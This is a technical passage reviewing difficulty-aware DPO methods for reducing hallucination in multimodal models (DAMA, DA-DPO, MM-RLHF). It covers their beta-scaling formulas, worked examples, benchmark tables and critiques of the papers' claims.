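DAMA's data side sets beta for each pair, using a measure that Lu and colleagues compute before training starts. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text, so a language model such as LLaMA-3 first splits both answers into short, self-contained sub-sentences. CLIP then scores each sub-sentence against the image. A softmax over the scores from both answers together turns them into shares that add up to one, and DAMA subtracts the rejected answer's total share from the preferred answer's:

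$$P_j = \frac{\exp(C_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p+q} \exp(C_k)}, \qquad \delta = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{preferred}} P_j \;-\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{rejected}} P_j$$

$C_j$ is the CLIP score of sub-sentence $j$, and the preferred and rejected answers have $p$ and $q$ sub-sentences. The difference $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. DAMA compares it with the dataset's average difference $\bar{\delta}$ and scales beta by the result:

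$$\alpha_D = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar{\delta})}, \qquad \beta_D = \alpha_D \cdot \beta$$

Lu and colleagues call $\alpha_D$ the pair's "hardness", although a higher value means an easier pair. The sigmoid keeps $\alpha_D$ within narrow limits (0.54 to 1.46 if $\bar{\delta}$ is zero), so beta never becomes negative or very large. This may be why setting beta separately for each pair did not harm DAMA as it did β-DPO.

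Lu and colleagues do not state which of two possible scales their CLIP scores use, and the choice changes what $\delta$ measures. The raw score is a cosine, typically around 0.2 to 0.3, but when CLIP classifies images, it multiplies cosines by about 100 before applying a softmax.

Suppose a language model splits caption A of the motorcycle photograph into "There is a motorcycle", "The motorcycle is parked at the kerb" and "Nobody is on the motorcycle", with made-up cosines of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24. Caption B becomes "A motorcycle is on a street", "A man is on the motorcycle" and "The motorcycle is moving", with cosines of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20. The table shows the results for this pair, and for a version where caption B has a fourth sub-sentence with a cosine of 0.22. The assumed values are a $\bar{\delta}$ of 0 for raw cosines and 0.3 for multiplied ones, and a base beta of 0.1.

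| Sub-sentences (A against B) | CLIP scale | δ | α_D | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | raw cosines | 0.013 | 1.007 | 0.101 |
| 3 against 3 | multiplied by 100 | 0.589 | 1.120 | 0.112 |
| 3 against 4 | raw cosines | −0.129 | 0.935 | 0.094 |
| 3 against 4 | multiplied by 100 | 0.574 | 1.114 | 0.111 |

With raw cosines, the softmax is nearly flat. Each of the six sub-sentences gets a share of 16% or 17%, and the pair looks almost average even though caption B is wrong about the main fact. Adding one sub-sentence to caption B then changes $\delta$ about ten times as much as the difference in content did, and makes the rejected caption appear to match the image better. In general, raw cosines make $\delta$ roughly equal to $(p-q)/(p+q)$, so the data side would mostly depend on the number of sub-sentences. With multiplied cosines, the best-matching sub-sentences dominate and the added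 fourth one hardly matters.

DAMA's training data limits the damage counting could do. It comes from *RLAIF-V*, in which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) balanced the pairs so that preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average. The counts should therefore not favour either side across the dataset, but they can still differ within a single pair, and beta would then vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

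An ablation gives an indirect clue to whether Lu and colleagues used raw cosines or multiplied them by 100. They replaced the softmax with a simpler ratio, the sum of the preferred answer's CLIP scores divided by the sum of the rejected answer's. On Object HalBench, 80.7% of descriptions were free of hallucination with this ratio and 82.5% with the softmax, compared with 78.3% for DPO. The ratio is the same on both scales, and it also depends on the number of sub-sentences. For the motorcycle pair, it would give a beta within about 3% of the softmax's with raw cosines. If Lu and colleagues used raw cosines, the two versions were nearly identical, and the difference in their results is probably noise. If they multiplied by 100, the difference may be real. But they attribute it to the softmax smoothing out large differences between scores, and multiplying by 100 has the opposite effect.

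### Measuring the model with reward gaps

The CLIP measure stays the same throughout training, however well the model has learned a pair. DAMA's model side therefore adds a second factor, which it recalculates for every batch. It computes the reward gap of each of the 16 pairs in the batch, discards the four whose gaps are furthest from a running mean and averages the other 12. The factor compares this average, $\bar{R}_B$, with the running mean, $\bar{R}$:

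$$\alpha_M = \frac{\sigma(\bar{R}_B)}{\sigma(\bar{R})}$$

The model trains only on the 12 remaining pairs, and the running mean then moves a tenth of the way towards the batch's average. Most of this comes from β-DPO, but DAMA replaces the linear rule with a sigmoid ratio and the random draw with a fixed cut-off.

DAMA multiplies beta by both factors, so $\beta_C = \beta \cdot \alpha_D \cdot \alpha_M$. If the running mean is 1.0 and the batch average is 1.4, $\alpha_M$ is 1.10. With an $\alpha_D$ of 1.12 from the motorcycle pair, beta rises from 0.1 to 0.123. Lu and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the two factors, but multiplication did clearly better. One difference is that multiplication allows larger changes, since two factors of 1.1 multiply to 1.21 but average to 1.1.

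This description simplifies the printed formulas, which contain two oddities. First, they divide each reward gap by the running mean before averaging, but the running mean starts at zero. On the first batch the model is still identical to the reference model, so every reward gap is also zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The program that produced the results must do something else at that step.

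The formula for the average is also odd. It adds up the gaps of the pairs the filter keeps and divides by $N-K$, where $N$ is the batch size of 16 and $K$ is the "selected size" of 12. This divides the sum of 12 gaps by 4, which makes the average three times too large. The intended divisor was presumably $K$.

These details matter because the factor hardly changes in the simplified version. The running mean mostly reflects the last ten or so batches, so it stays close to the current average, and the sigmoid shrinks the remaining difference. If the running mean is 2 and batch averages vary between 1.5 and 2.5, beta varies only between 0.093 and 0.105. Beta varies even less as the gaps grow, because the sigmoid is flatter at larger values and the factor stays closer to one.

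Under a different reading, the model side would shift beta by much more than a few percent. If the program keeps a running mean of the original gaps but divides the batch's gaps by it, the batch average is always about one. The factor then starts near 1.46, when the running mean is close to zero, and falls towards 0.73 as the gaps grow. Beta would drop from about 0.146 to 0.073 during training, and individual batches would have little effect on it. The formulas as printed do not describe this calculation.

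### What a larger beta does

Lu and colleagues describe a large beta as stronger regularisation, which prevents overfitting on easy pairs, and a small beta as a looser constraint, which prevents underfitting on hard ones. Wu and colleagues likewise hold that a low beta means aggressive updates. *SP²DPO* (2026), which sets a beta for each pair of text answers by analysing their content in advance, describes the opposite effect, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones keeping the model closer to the reference.

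The mathematics supports each account at a different stage of training. Let $u$ be the log-ratio difference, which is the reward gap before multiplying by beta. A pair's loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta u)$, and the strength with which training pushes $u$ upwards is

$$w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$$

In ordinary DPO, the beta in front is the same for every pair and has no effect on their relative weights. In DAMA it differs between pairs. A larger beta increases the first part of $w$ but, once $u$ is positive, reduces the second. The derivative shows which effect is stronger:

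$$\frac{dw}{d\beta} = \sigma(-\beta u)\,\big[1 - \beta u\,\sigma(\beta u)\big]$$

This is positive until $\beta u\,\sigma(\beta u)$ reaches one, at a reward gap of about 1.28. A slightly larger beta strengthens the update below that gap and weakens it above.

| Log-ratio difference u | Update weight, beta 0.05 | Update weight, beta 0.1 | Update weight, beta 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.176 |
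| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

Every pair starts at $u = 0$, where doubling beta doubles the update, as *SP²DPO* describes. By $u = 20$, the largest beta gives the weakest update, which is the effect Lu and colleagues have in mind. The update also fades sooner with a larger beta. It falls to half its initial strength when $u$ reaches about 1.1 divided by beta, which is 11 for a beta of 0.1 and 2.2 for a beta of 0.5. This could explain why a beta of 0.5 hurt on Wu and colleagues' close pairs, since the model may have stopped learning from them too early. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024), which compares sets of text answers, reports that a beta of 0.01 matched higher settings with far fewer passes over the data, and gives a similar explanation.

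If DAMA gives an easy pair a beta of 0.13 and a hard pair a beta of 0.07, their initial updates are 0.065 and 0.035, respectively. DAMA therefore favours the easy pair at first, contrary to its purpose. The easy pair's update becomes weaker than under ordinary DPO only when its $u$ passes about 11.

Later in training, the easy pair might have reached a $u$ of 40 and the hard pair only 5. With a beta of 0.1 for both, their updates would be 0.0018 and 0.038. DAMA's betas reduce these to 0.0007 and 0.029. The hard pair's update is weaker than under DPO, but it is now 41 times as strong as the easy pair's, up from 21 times. It also weakens more slowly as $u$ rises, falling to half its initial strength at a $u$ of about 16 instead of 11.

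The relative strength probably matters more, because Wu and colleagues trained with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking every update by the same factor changes little. DAMA can therefore shift training towards hard pairs, but it does so late and mainly by weakening easy pairs, which already contributed little. Lu and colleagues trained for four passes over the data, so the later stage may well have covered most of the training for many easy pairs.

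### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 22,000 preference pairs released with RLAIF-V, which took seven hours on four GPUs. They report the percentage of Object HalBench descriptions and object mentions that are free of hallucination, so higher is better:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions free of hallucination (%) | Object mentions free of hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
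| Untrained | 47.8 | 73.1 |
| DPO | 78.3 | 89.5 |
| Data side only | 82.5 | 90.6 |
| Model side only | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Both (DAMA) | 90.9 | 95.3 |

According to the abstract, DAMA "reduces" hallucination by 90.0% and 95.3%, but these are approximately the percentages of descriptions and object mentions that are free of hallucination. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 52.2% to 9.1%, a reduction of 83%. For object mentions, the reduction is 83% or 84%, because the paper gives two different rates for the untrained model (73.1% and 71.2% free of hallucination). Most of the reduction comes from DPO. Compared with DPO, DAMA lowers the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 21.7% to 9.1%, a reduction of 58%. The paper understates this result as a 16.1% improvement because it compares the percentages free of hallucination.

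The model side contributes more than the data side. Adapting to the model alone adds 9.7 points to DPO's result, and adapting to the data with the CLIP measure adds another 2.9. Lu and colleagues infer from the data side's small effect that the pairs were already of high quality, but it could equally mean that the CLIP measure measures difficulty poorly.

The model side's large effect is harder to explain. Even without its filter, it reached 86.7%, 8.4 points above DPO, which would be surprising if beta stayed within a few percent of 0.1. Lu and colleagues didn't report DPO with other fixed betas or a simple schedule, or compare DAMA with β-DPO. Without those runs, it's unclear whether the benefit comes from adjusting beta for each batch or from a better average beta.

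The filter raised the result from 86.7% to 88.0%, a difference small enough to be noise. Which pairs were discarded mattered more. Removing only the "bottom" pairs lowered the result to 76.4%, below ordinary DPO, while removing only the "top" pairs gave 86.3%. The paper defines "bottom" as the pairs furthest from the running mean, but it defines the full filter the same way, and the full filter did much better. The paper's discussion makes more sense if "bottom" means the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, since it attributes the drop to overfitting to the top-ranked pairs. On that reading, leaving out the pairs the model separates worst lowered the result by more than the model side had raised it.

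Wu and colleagues found the reverse on text. Removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which also had the smallest gaps, improved their model. They suspect that many of those pairs had reversed labels. Label quality may explain the difference. In Yu and colleagues' own check, people agreed with 96.7% of the preferences RLAIF-V produced. A pair with a small gap in that data is probably hard but correctly labelled, whereas one in the HH dataset may be mislabelled.

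DAMA also outperformed DPO on the other benchmarks, including MM-Vet, which tests general skills such as reading text, spatial awareness and mathematics. The AMBER figures cover only yes/no questions.

| Model and training | Object HalBench, descriptions free of hallucination (%) | AMBER, accuracy (%) | MMHal-Bench, score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
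|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 47.8 | 73.9 | 1.95 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 31.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 78.3 | 75.5 | 2.15 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DAMA | 90.9 | 83.3 | 2.76 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V | 89.5 | 76.8 | 2.95 | 32.3 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, untrained | 50.0 | 71.2 | 2.36 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 36.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 84.5 | 78.5 | 2.59 | 48.0 | 74.0 | 35.4 |
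| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DAMA | 89.1 | 84.3 | 2.89 | 43.0 | 75.1 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4V | 86.4 | 83.4 | 3.49 | 28.1 | 98.0 | 67.7 |

DPO slightly lowered both models' scores on MM-Vet, while DAMA left them just above their starting points. The gains over DPO were smaller on the larger model. DAMA reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination by 30% on the 13-billion-parameter model and by 58% on the 7-billion one, and the larger model ended up slightly behind the smaller one on this benchmark. The abstract's claim that DAMA surpasses GPT-4V, OpenAI's first image-reading model, holds for Object HalBench. The 7-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4V on AMBER and is well behind it on the other three benchmarks.

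None of these results show whether DAMA's descriptions cover as much of the picture as DPO's. A model can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects, as Bunny partly did after mDPO training, and AMBER's yes/no questions do not detect this. Lu and colleagues present two examples in which DAMA's description is more detailed, and GPT-4 preferred DAMA's in both. But their prompt asked which description GPT-4 liked, without mentioning accuracy, and GPT-4's reasons were mostly about richness and vividness.

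### The comparison with RLAIF-V

The most informative comparison is with the method that supplied DAMA's data. In that method, Yu and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt from one model with the same settings, so that the answers would differ in accuracy more than in style. They split each answer into separate claims and had an open multimodal model judge each claim as a yes/no question. They marked the answer with fewer rejected claims as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO and repeated the process with new answers from the updated model.

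LLaVA-1.5-7B trained in this way is nearly level with DAMA on Object HalBench, where 89.5% of its descriptions are free of hallucination, compared with 90.9% of DAMA's. RLAIF-V is better on MMHal-Bench, where 32.3% of its answers contain a hallucination, compared with 41.0% of DAMA's. DAMA is better on AMBER, scoring 83.3% to RLAIF-V's 76.8%. But some of Yu and colleagues' smaller test runs scored about 80% on AMBER, so RLAIF-V's final figure may understate what DPO on such pairs can do. Small differences between the two methods mean little, because Lu and colleagues copied RLAIF-V's results from its paper and evaluated their own models with a specific version of GPT-4. The two papers also report slightly different results for the untrained model.

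RLAIF-V uses the standard DPO loss but does far better on Object HalBench than the DPO baseline in Lu and colleagues' experiments, which reached 78.3%. That baseline trained only on a fixed set of released pairs. Most of DAMA's advantage over DPO on this benchmark therefore disappears when DPO also trains on new answers from the model as it changes.

DAMA requires less computation than repeating the RLAIF-V procedure. Once the pairs exist, a language model splits the answers into sub-sentences and CLIP scores them. These steps run only once, and each training batch then needs only some extra arithmetic. RLAIF-V generates new answers in every round, splits them into claims and has a large model check each claim. Each round of RLAIF-V could also use DAMA's loss, but Lu and colleagues did not test this combination.

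RLAIF-V's labels could also be used to measure difficulty. A pair is easy if the labelling model rejected five claims in one answer and none in the other, and hard if it rejected two and one. These counts are based directly on the errors that training is supposed to remove, unlike a flat softmax over CLIP scores. They depend on the labelling model's judgement, as does the choice of preferred answer.

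## Estimating which preference pairs are hard: DA-DPO

Counting rejected claims would measure difficulty directly, but most preference datasets don't include these counts. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues estimate difficulty from the image and the two answers, using two existing models and no new labels. They designed the method to correct a side effect of preference training, in which the model hallucinates less but gets worse at ordinary questions about images. They suspect that the cause is overfitting to easy pairs.

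Most of the DA-DPO experiments use BPO, a dataset of 180,000 preference pairs. Its rejected answers were made to be wrong, either by weakening a model's view of the image before it answered or by having a language model insert errors into an answer.

### Two gaps and a multiplier

The first estimate is a CLIP gap, the preferred answer's CLIP cosine similarity to the image minus the rejected answer's. DAMA splits long answers so that CLIP can process all of them, but DA-DPO keeps only the beginning. An invented object in the last sentence of a long description may therefore have no effect on the gap.

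The second estimate is a likelihood gap. LLaVA-1.5-7B computes the log-probability of each answer given the image and the question, and DA-DPO subtracts the rejected answer's from the preferred answer's. The two gaps are on different scales, so DA-DPO converts each to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{c} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu_c}{s_c}\right), \qquad \hat{m} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \mu_m}{s_m}\right)$$

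Here $c$ is the CLIP gap and $m$ the likelihood gap, $\mu$ and $s$ are each gap's mean and standard deviation over the dataset, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. An average pair scores 0.5 on both. DA-DPO then combines the scores and multiplies beta by the result:

$$f = 1 + \frac{a_c\,\hat{c} + a_m\,\hat{m}}{a_c + a_m}, \qquad \beta_{\text{pair}} = f \cdot \beta$$

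Each weight, $a_c$ or $a_m$, is the share of training pairs for which its estimator ranks the preferred answer higher. The factor $f$ runs from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest. Adding 1 keeps beta away from zero, where training could collapse.

Suppose the preferred answer for the motorcycle photograph is "A motorcycle is parked at the kerb with nobody on it." The table shows the calculation for two rejected answers with made-up scores. The assumed mean and standard deviation are 0.03 and 0.04 for the CLIP gap, and 4 and 11 for the likelihood gap. The weights are 53% for CLIP and 47% for LLaVA, as on BPO, and the base beta is 0.2, as in the main experiments.

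| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer | "A cat is asleep on a kitchen table." | "A man is riding a motorcycle down the street." |
| CLIP cosines, preferred and rejected | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.26, 0.24 |
| CLIP gap and its score | 0.11, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.40 |
| Log-probabilities, preferred and rejected | −20, −37 | −20, −15 |
| Likelihood gap and its score | 17, 0.88 | −5, 0.21 |
| Factor f | 1.93 | 1.31 |
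| Beta | 0.386 | 0.262 |

As in DAMA, the larger beta initially gives the easy pair a stronger update, here by about 50%. The hard pair gets the stronger update only once the log-ratio difference exceeds about 4.

The two estimators do well on different kinds of data. On BPO's captions, a larger CLIP-type model (EVA-CLIP 8B) ranked the preferred answer higher 89% of the time, while LLaVA did so 51% of the time, no better than guessing. On questions about images, LLaVA was right for 85% of pairs and EVA-CLIP for 59%. DA-DPO nevertheless uses one set of weights for the whole dataset. The exact weights mattered little in Qiu and colleagues' tests. With CLIP's weight anywhere from 40% to 80%, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination stayed between 28.0% and 28.6%, compared with 31.9% for CLIP alone and 29.9% for LLaVA alone.

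Making the estimates takes much less compute than training a reward model. For the 180,000 pairs, CLIP needs 0.7 GPU hours and LLaVA about 40, whereas training a reward model would take about 242 GPU hours and running it another 40. The added compute may be even lower when the reference model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, because DPO already needs that model's probabilities for both answers and DA-DPO can reuse them.

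### Does DPO overfit to easy pairs?

To see what DPO learns from pairs of different difficulty, Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of BPO and tracked its implicit rewards on the other 10%. They sorted the held-out pairs by difficulty into four equal buckets, once for each of three difficulty measures. They ran both DPO and DA-DPO with three random seeds.

The harder buckets had lower rewards throughout training, under both methods. With DA-DPO, the rewards of the easier buckets rose more slowly. The seeds barely differed. To summarise each run in one number, they took the area between the easiest bucket's reward curve and the hardest bucket's:

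$$\text{AUG} = \int_0^T \big[R_{\text{easiest}}(t) - R_{\text{hardest}}(t)\big]\,dt$$

$R$ is a bucket's reward at training step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The area was smaller with DA-DPO on all three measures, which Qiu and colleagues interpret as less overfitting.

The curves show that DPO learns easy pairs faster, as Lu and colleagues also found, but they are weaker evidence of overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training data and badly on new data, but these rewards come from held-out pairs, and the rewards for the easy ones kept improving. The area would also shrink if a method learned less from every pair. Dividing it by the average reward would have helped separate the two explanations.

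### What DA-DPO recovers

The benchmarks of general ability give better evidence of a problem. GQA has questions about objects and their relations in real photographs, and SEED-Bench has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. LLaVA-OneVision is a newer and stronger model than LLaVA-1.5.

| Model and training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects covered (%) | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) | LLaVA-Bench |
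|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 36.4 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, untrained | 33.9 | 52.4 | 56.3 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 45.7 | 61.9 | 39.0 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DA-DPO | 32.2 | 59.0 | 37.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 74.5 |
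| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 70.4 | 74.8 | 41.3 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 28.0 | 59.2 | 75.6 | 73.7 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO hardly changed the hallucination rate on AMBER and lowered the GQA score by 16.7 points. DA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate to 28.0% and brought the GQA score back up to 59.8%, but its coverage was one point lower than DPO's. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 50% with DA-DPO and 53% with DPO, though the average score did not improve.

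The large drop on GQA comes from one set of released weights, which Qiu and colleagues evaluated instead of training their own baseline, and is not typical of DPO. When they trained the same model with DPO on 10,000 pairs from two other datasets, the GQA score fell by only 2.2 and 1.3 points. DA-DPO made little difference to GQA on these datasets, but it lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.5% to 29.7% with one and from 33.7% to 27.6% with the other.

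On LLaVA-OneVision, DA-DPO almost fully restored the scores on GQA and SEED-Bench, but not on LLaVA-Bench or the cognition part of MME, a set of yes/no questions. The LLaVA-Bench score stayed 6.3 points below its starting value, and the MME cognition score fell from 406 to 365 with DPO and to 382 with DA-DPO. The model also described less of each picture. Coverage fell from 74.8% to 66.5% with DPO and to 64.1% with DA-DPO, so some of the reduction in hallucination probably comes from saying less. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by 17% during training, from 8.4% to 7.0%, while the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell by 26%.

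A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed a similar tradeoff. After DA-DPO training on 50,000 pairs, the hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 48.8% to 42.3%, but coverage also fell, from 68.0% to 57.6%. Scores dropped from 62.5% to 56.4% on GQA and from 88.6 to 80.6 on POPE, which tests whether the model knows which objects are present. Qiu and colleagues say the model retained its general ability, but this is true only on SEED-Bench and, roughly, on MME.

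### How much of the gain comes from a higher beta

DA-DPO's factor averages about 1.5, so a base beta of 0.2 becomes about 0.3 on average. The DPO baseline in the main results used 0.1. DA-DPO could therefore have done better simply because its beta was three times as high, without any help from the difficulty estimates. This is the comparison that was missing for DAMA, and here Qiu and colleagues did run it, on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

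| Training | Base beta | Average beta | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30.0 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 45.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 0.4 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DA-DPO | 0.1 | about 0.15 | 32.5 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
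| DA-DPO | 0.2 | about 0.3 | 28.0 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| DA-DPO | 0.3 | about 0.45 | 25.8 | 38.6 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| DA-DPO | 0.4 | about 0.6 | 28.4 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 62.2 |

Most of DA-DPO's gains over plain DPO on AMBER and GQA disappear when plain DPO uses a higher beta of 0.3. Plain DPO then has a hallucination rate of 29.4% on AMBER, only 1.4 points above DA-DPO's. Its GQA score is 56.8%, so the higher beta accounts for 11.5 of the 14.5 points that DA-DPO recovered.

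In the other two columns, Object HalBench and SEED-Bench, every DA-DPO run beats every DPO run, whatever the beta. Difficulty weighting does seem to help on these benchmarks.

SEED-Bench scores are unstable, though. DPO's score drops by almost ten points when beta increases from 0.1 to 0.2, then rises again. Replacing CLIP with EVA-CLIP 8B lowered DA-DPO's score from 64.8% to 56.2%, below the DPO baseline. Yet the best combination used EVA-CLIP with likelihoods from LLaVA-OneVision. With that pair, the SEED-Bench score rose to 65.5% and the hallucination rate on AMBER fell to 25.5%, although coverage also fell. So EVA-CLIP is not simply a bad estimator, and the 8.6-point drop may be mostly variation between runs.

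Qiu and colleagues describe performance as similar across these estimators and attribute this to the normalisation, which they say preserves only the ranking of the pairs. But the normal distribution preserves more than the ranking, since two pairs with nearly equal gaps get nearly equal scores. When they used only the ranking, with scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 31.3%, compared with 28.0% for the normal distribution.

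### Deleting easy pairs

If easy pairs do harm, deleting them should help. Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% of BPO and trained on the rest with plain DPO. Hallucination rates on Object HalBench were 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7%, compared with 43.3% for DPO on all pairs. The first two are slightly lower than DA-DPO's 39.7% in the main results, although the comparison with filtering lists DA-DPO at 37.7%.

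Weighting does better than filtering on general ability. The filtered models scored 53% to 56% on GQA, against 59.8% for DA-DPO, and 50% to 52% on SEED-Bench, against 64.8%. Qiu and colleagues argue that deletion removes variety along with the uninformative pairs, which seems plausible. Deleting half the data also halves the number of updates in a single pass, so the models differ in training length as well as in data.

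### Hard, mislabelled or misjudged

They also trained a separate model with plain DPO on each quarter of the data. By the CLIP gap, harder pairs were clearly more useful for Object HalBench. By the likelihood gap, they weren't:

| Quarter of the pairs | CLIP gap: Object HalBench (%) | CLIP gap: AMBER (%) | Likelihood gap: Object HalBench (%) | Likelihood gap: AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 41.3 | 37.6 | 46.7 | 35.4 |
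| Second hardest | 43.0 | 37.5 | 42.3 | 32.3 |
| Second easiest | 51.0 | 37.9 | 48.3 | 30.5 |
| Easiest | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 32.4 |

All figures are percentages of descriptions that contain a hallucination. On Object HalBench, training on only the hardest quarter of pairs by CLIP gap worked at least as well as training on the full dataset, while training on the easiest quarter barely improved on the untrained model. This is good evidence for DA-DPO's premise. On AMBER, however, the quarters ranked by CLIP gap hardly differed, and when pairs were ranked by likelihood, the hardest quarter did worst, which is evidence against the premise.

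Qiu and colleagues conclude that the second-hardest quarter of preference pairs is the most useful. They suspect that the hardest quarter contains bad labels, such as "rejected" answers that are correct, but they did not check how many.

The hardest quarter could cause trouble because its labels may be wrong. Both gaps keep their sign, so the hardest pairs are those where the estimator scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one, not those where the scores are close. LLaVA scores the rejected answer higher in 36% of BPO's pairs, so its hardest quarter consists entirely of such pairs. CLIP does so in about a quarter of pairs, so its hardest quarter consists almost entirely of them. The good result from CLIP's hardest quarter suggests that the labels there are mostly right, as one would expect when the rejected answers contain deliberate errors. In a dataset with noisier labels,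 the same rule could give the lowest beta, and so the longest-lasting updates, to mislabeled pairs.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question for text-only models. It measures a pair's difficulty by the DPO loss it gets from a model trained on other pairs. A high loss means this model prefers the rejected answer. On four models and two datasets, training on the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs worked better than training on all of them. Bad labels did not seem to be the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent the decline in performance. Gao and colleagues think the hardest pairs are too hard for the model. In their tests on one model family, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion one.

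*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the reverse, using almost the same measurement. It keeps the pairs with the smallest reward gaps under a DPO-trained model, on the grounds that a model has most to learn from them. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues describe the findings on this question as contradictory.

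Differences in label quality may explain some of the contradiction, as they may for DAMA and β-DPO. *Uni-DPO*, another method for text models, weights pairs separately by their quality and by how well the model currently handles them. For multimodal models, the results by quarter suggest giving the most weight to moderately hard pairs, whereas DA-DPO's factor keeps falling through to the hardest pairs.

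### MM-RLHF and the case for confident pairs

Zhang and colleagues seem to take the opposite position in *MM-RLHF*. They argue that pairs with a wide, clear difference are the most informative and should influence training more.

Their argument starts from a different kind of data, a set of over 120,000 answer pairs ranked by human annotators. To build it, they selected 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety from 10 million examples, clustering the images by CLIP features for variety. Strong models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B answered the questions. More than 50 annotators then spent two months scoring and ranking the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and explained their judgments in writing. If all the answers to a question were bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added an error to one to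 create a rejected answer.

Zhang and colleagues train on every pair of answers with different ranks. The first and fourth answers to a question usually differ clearly, but the third and fourth may be so close in quality that a person could reasonably have ranked them the other way. A small estimated difference in this data therefore suggests an uncertain label. In BPO, the errors are inserted deliberately, so a small difference more likely means that the estimator missed the error.

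To measure the difference, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique of each answer before scoring it. On 170 test pairs from their own data, it agreed with the human ranking 85% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o and 75% for a version trained without critiques. Their "dynamic reward scaling" then sets beta from the margin $\delta$, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's:

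$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\,\big[1 + s\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big]$$

The base value $\beta_0$ is 0.1, and $s$ and $k$ are both 0.5 by default. A narrow margin of 0.5 gives a beta of 0.111, and a wide margin of 4 gives 0.143. When the margin is negative, meaning the reward model disagrees with the annotators, the formula falls below 0.1 and eventually below zero. Zhang and colleagues, however, restrict beta to the range from 0.1 to 0.15.

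So beta increases with the size of the difference, as it does in DA-DPO and DAMA. The papers explain the effect of a higher beta differently. Zhang and colleagues present it as a stronger update for confident pairs, and Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *MM-RLHF*, repeat that description in their survey. Qiu and colleagues present the same change as a limit on how far easy pairs can move the model. Yi-Fan Zhang and Junkang Wu co-wrote both *MM-RLHF* and *DAMA*, which gives the second explanation.

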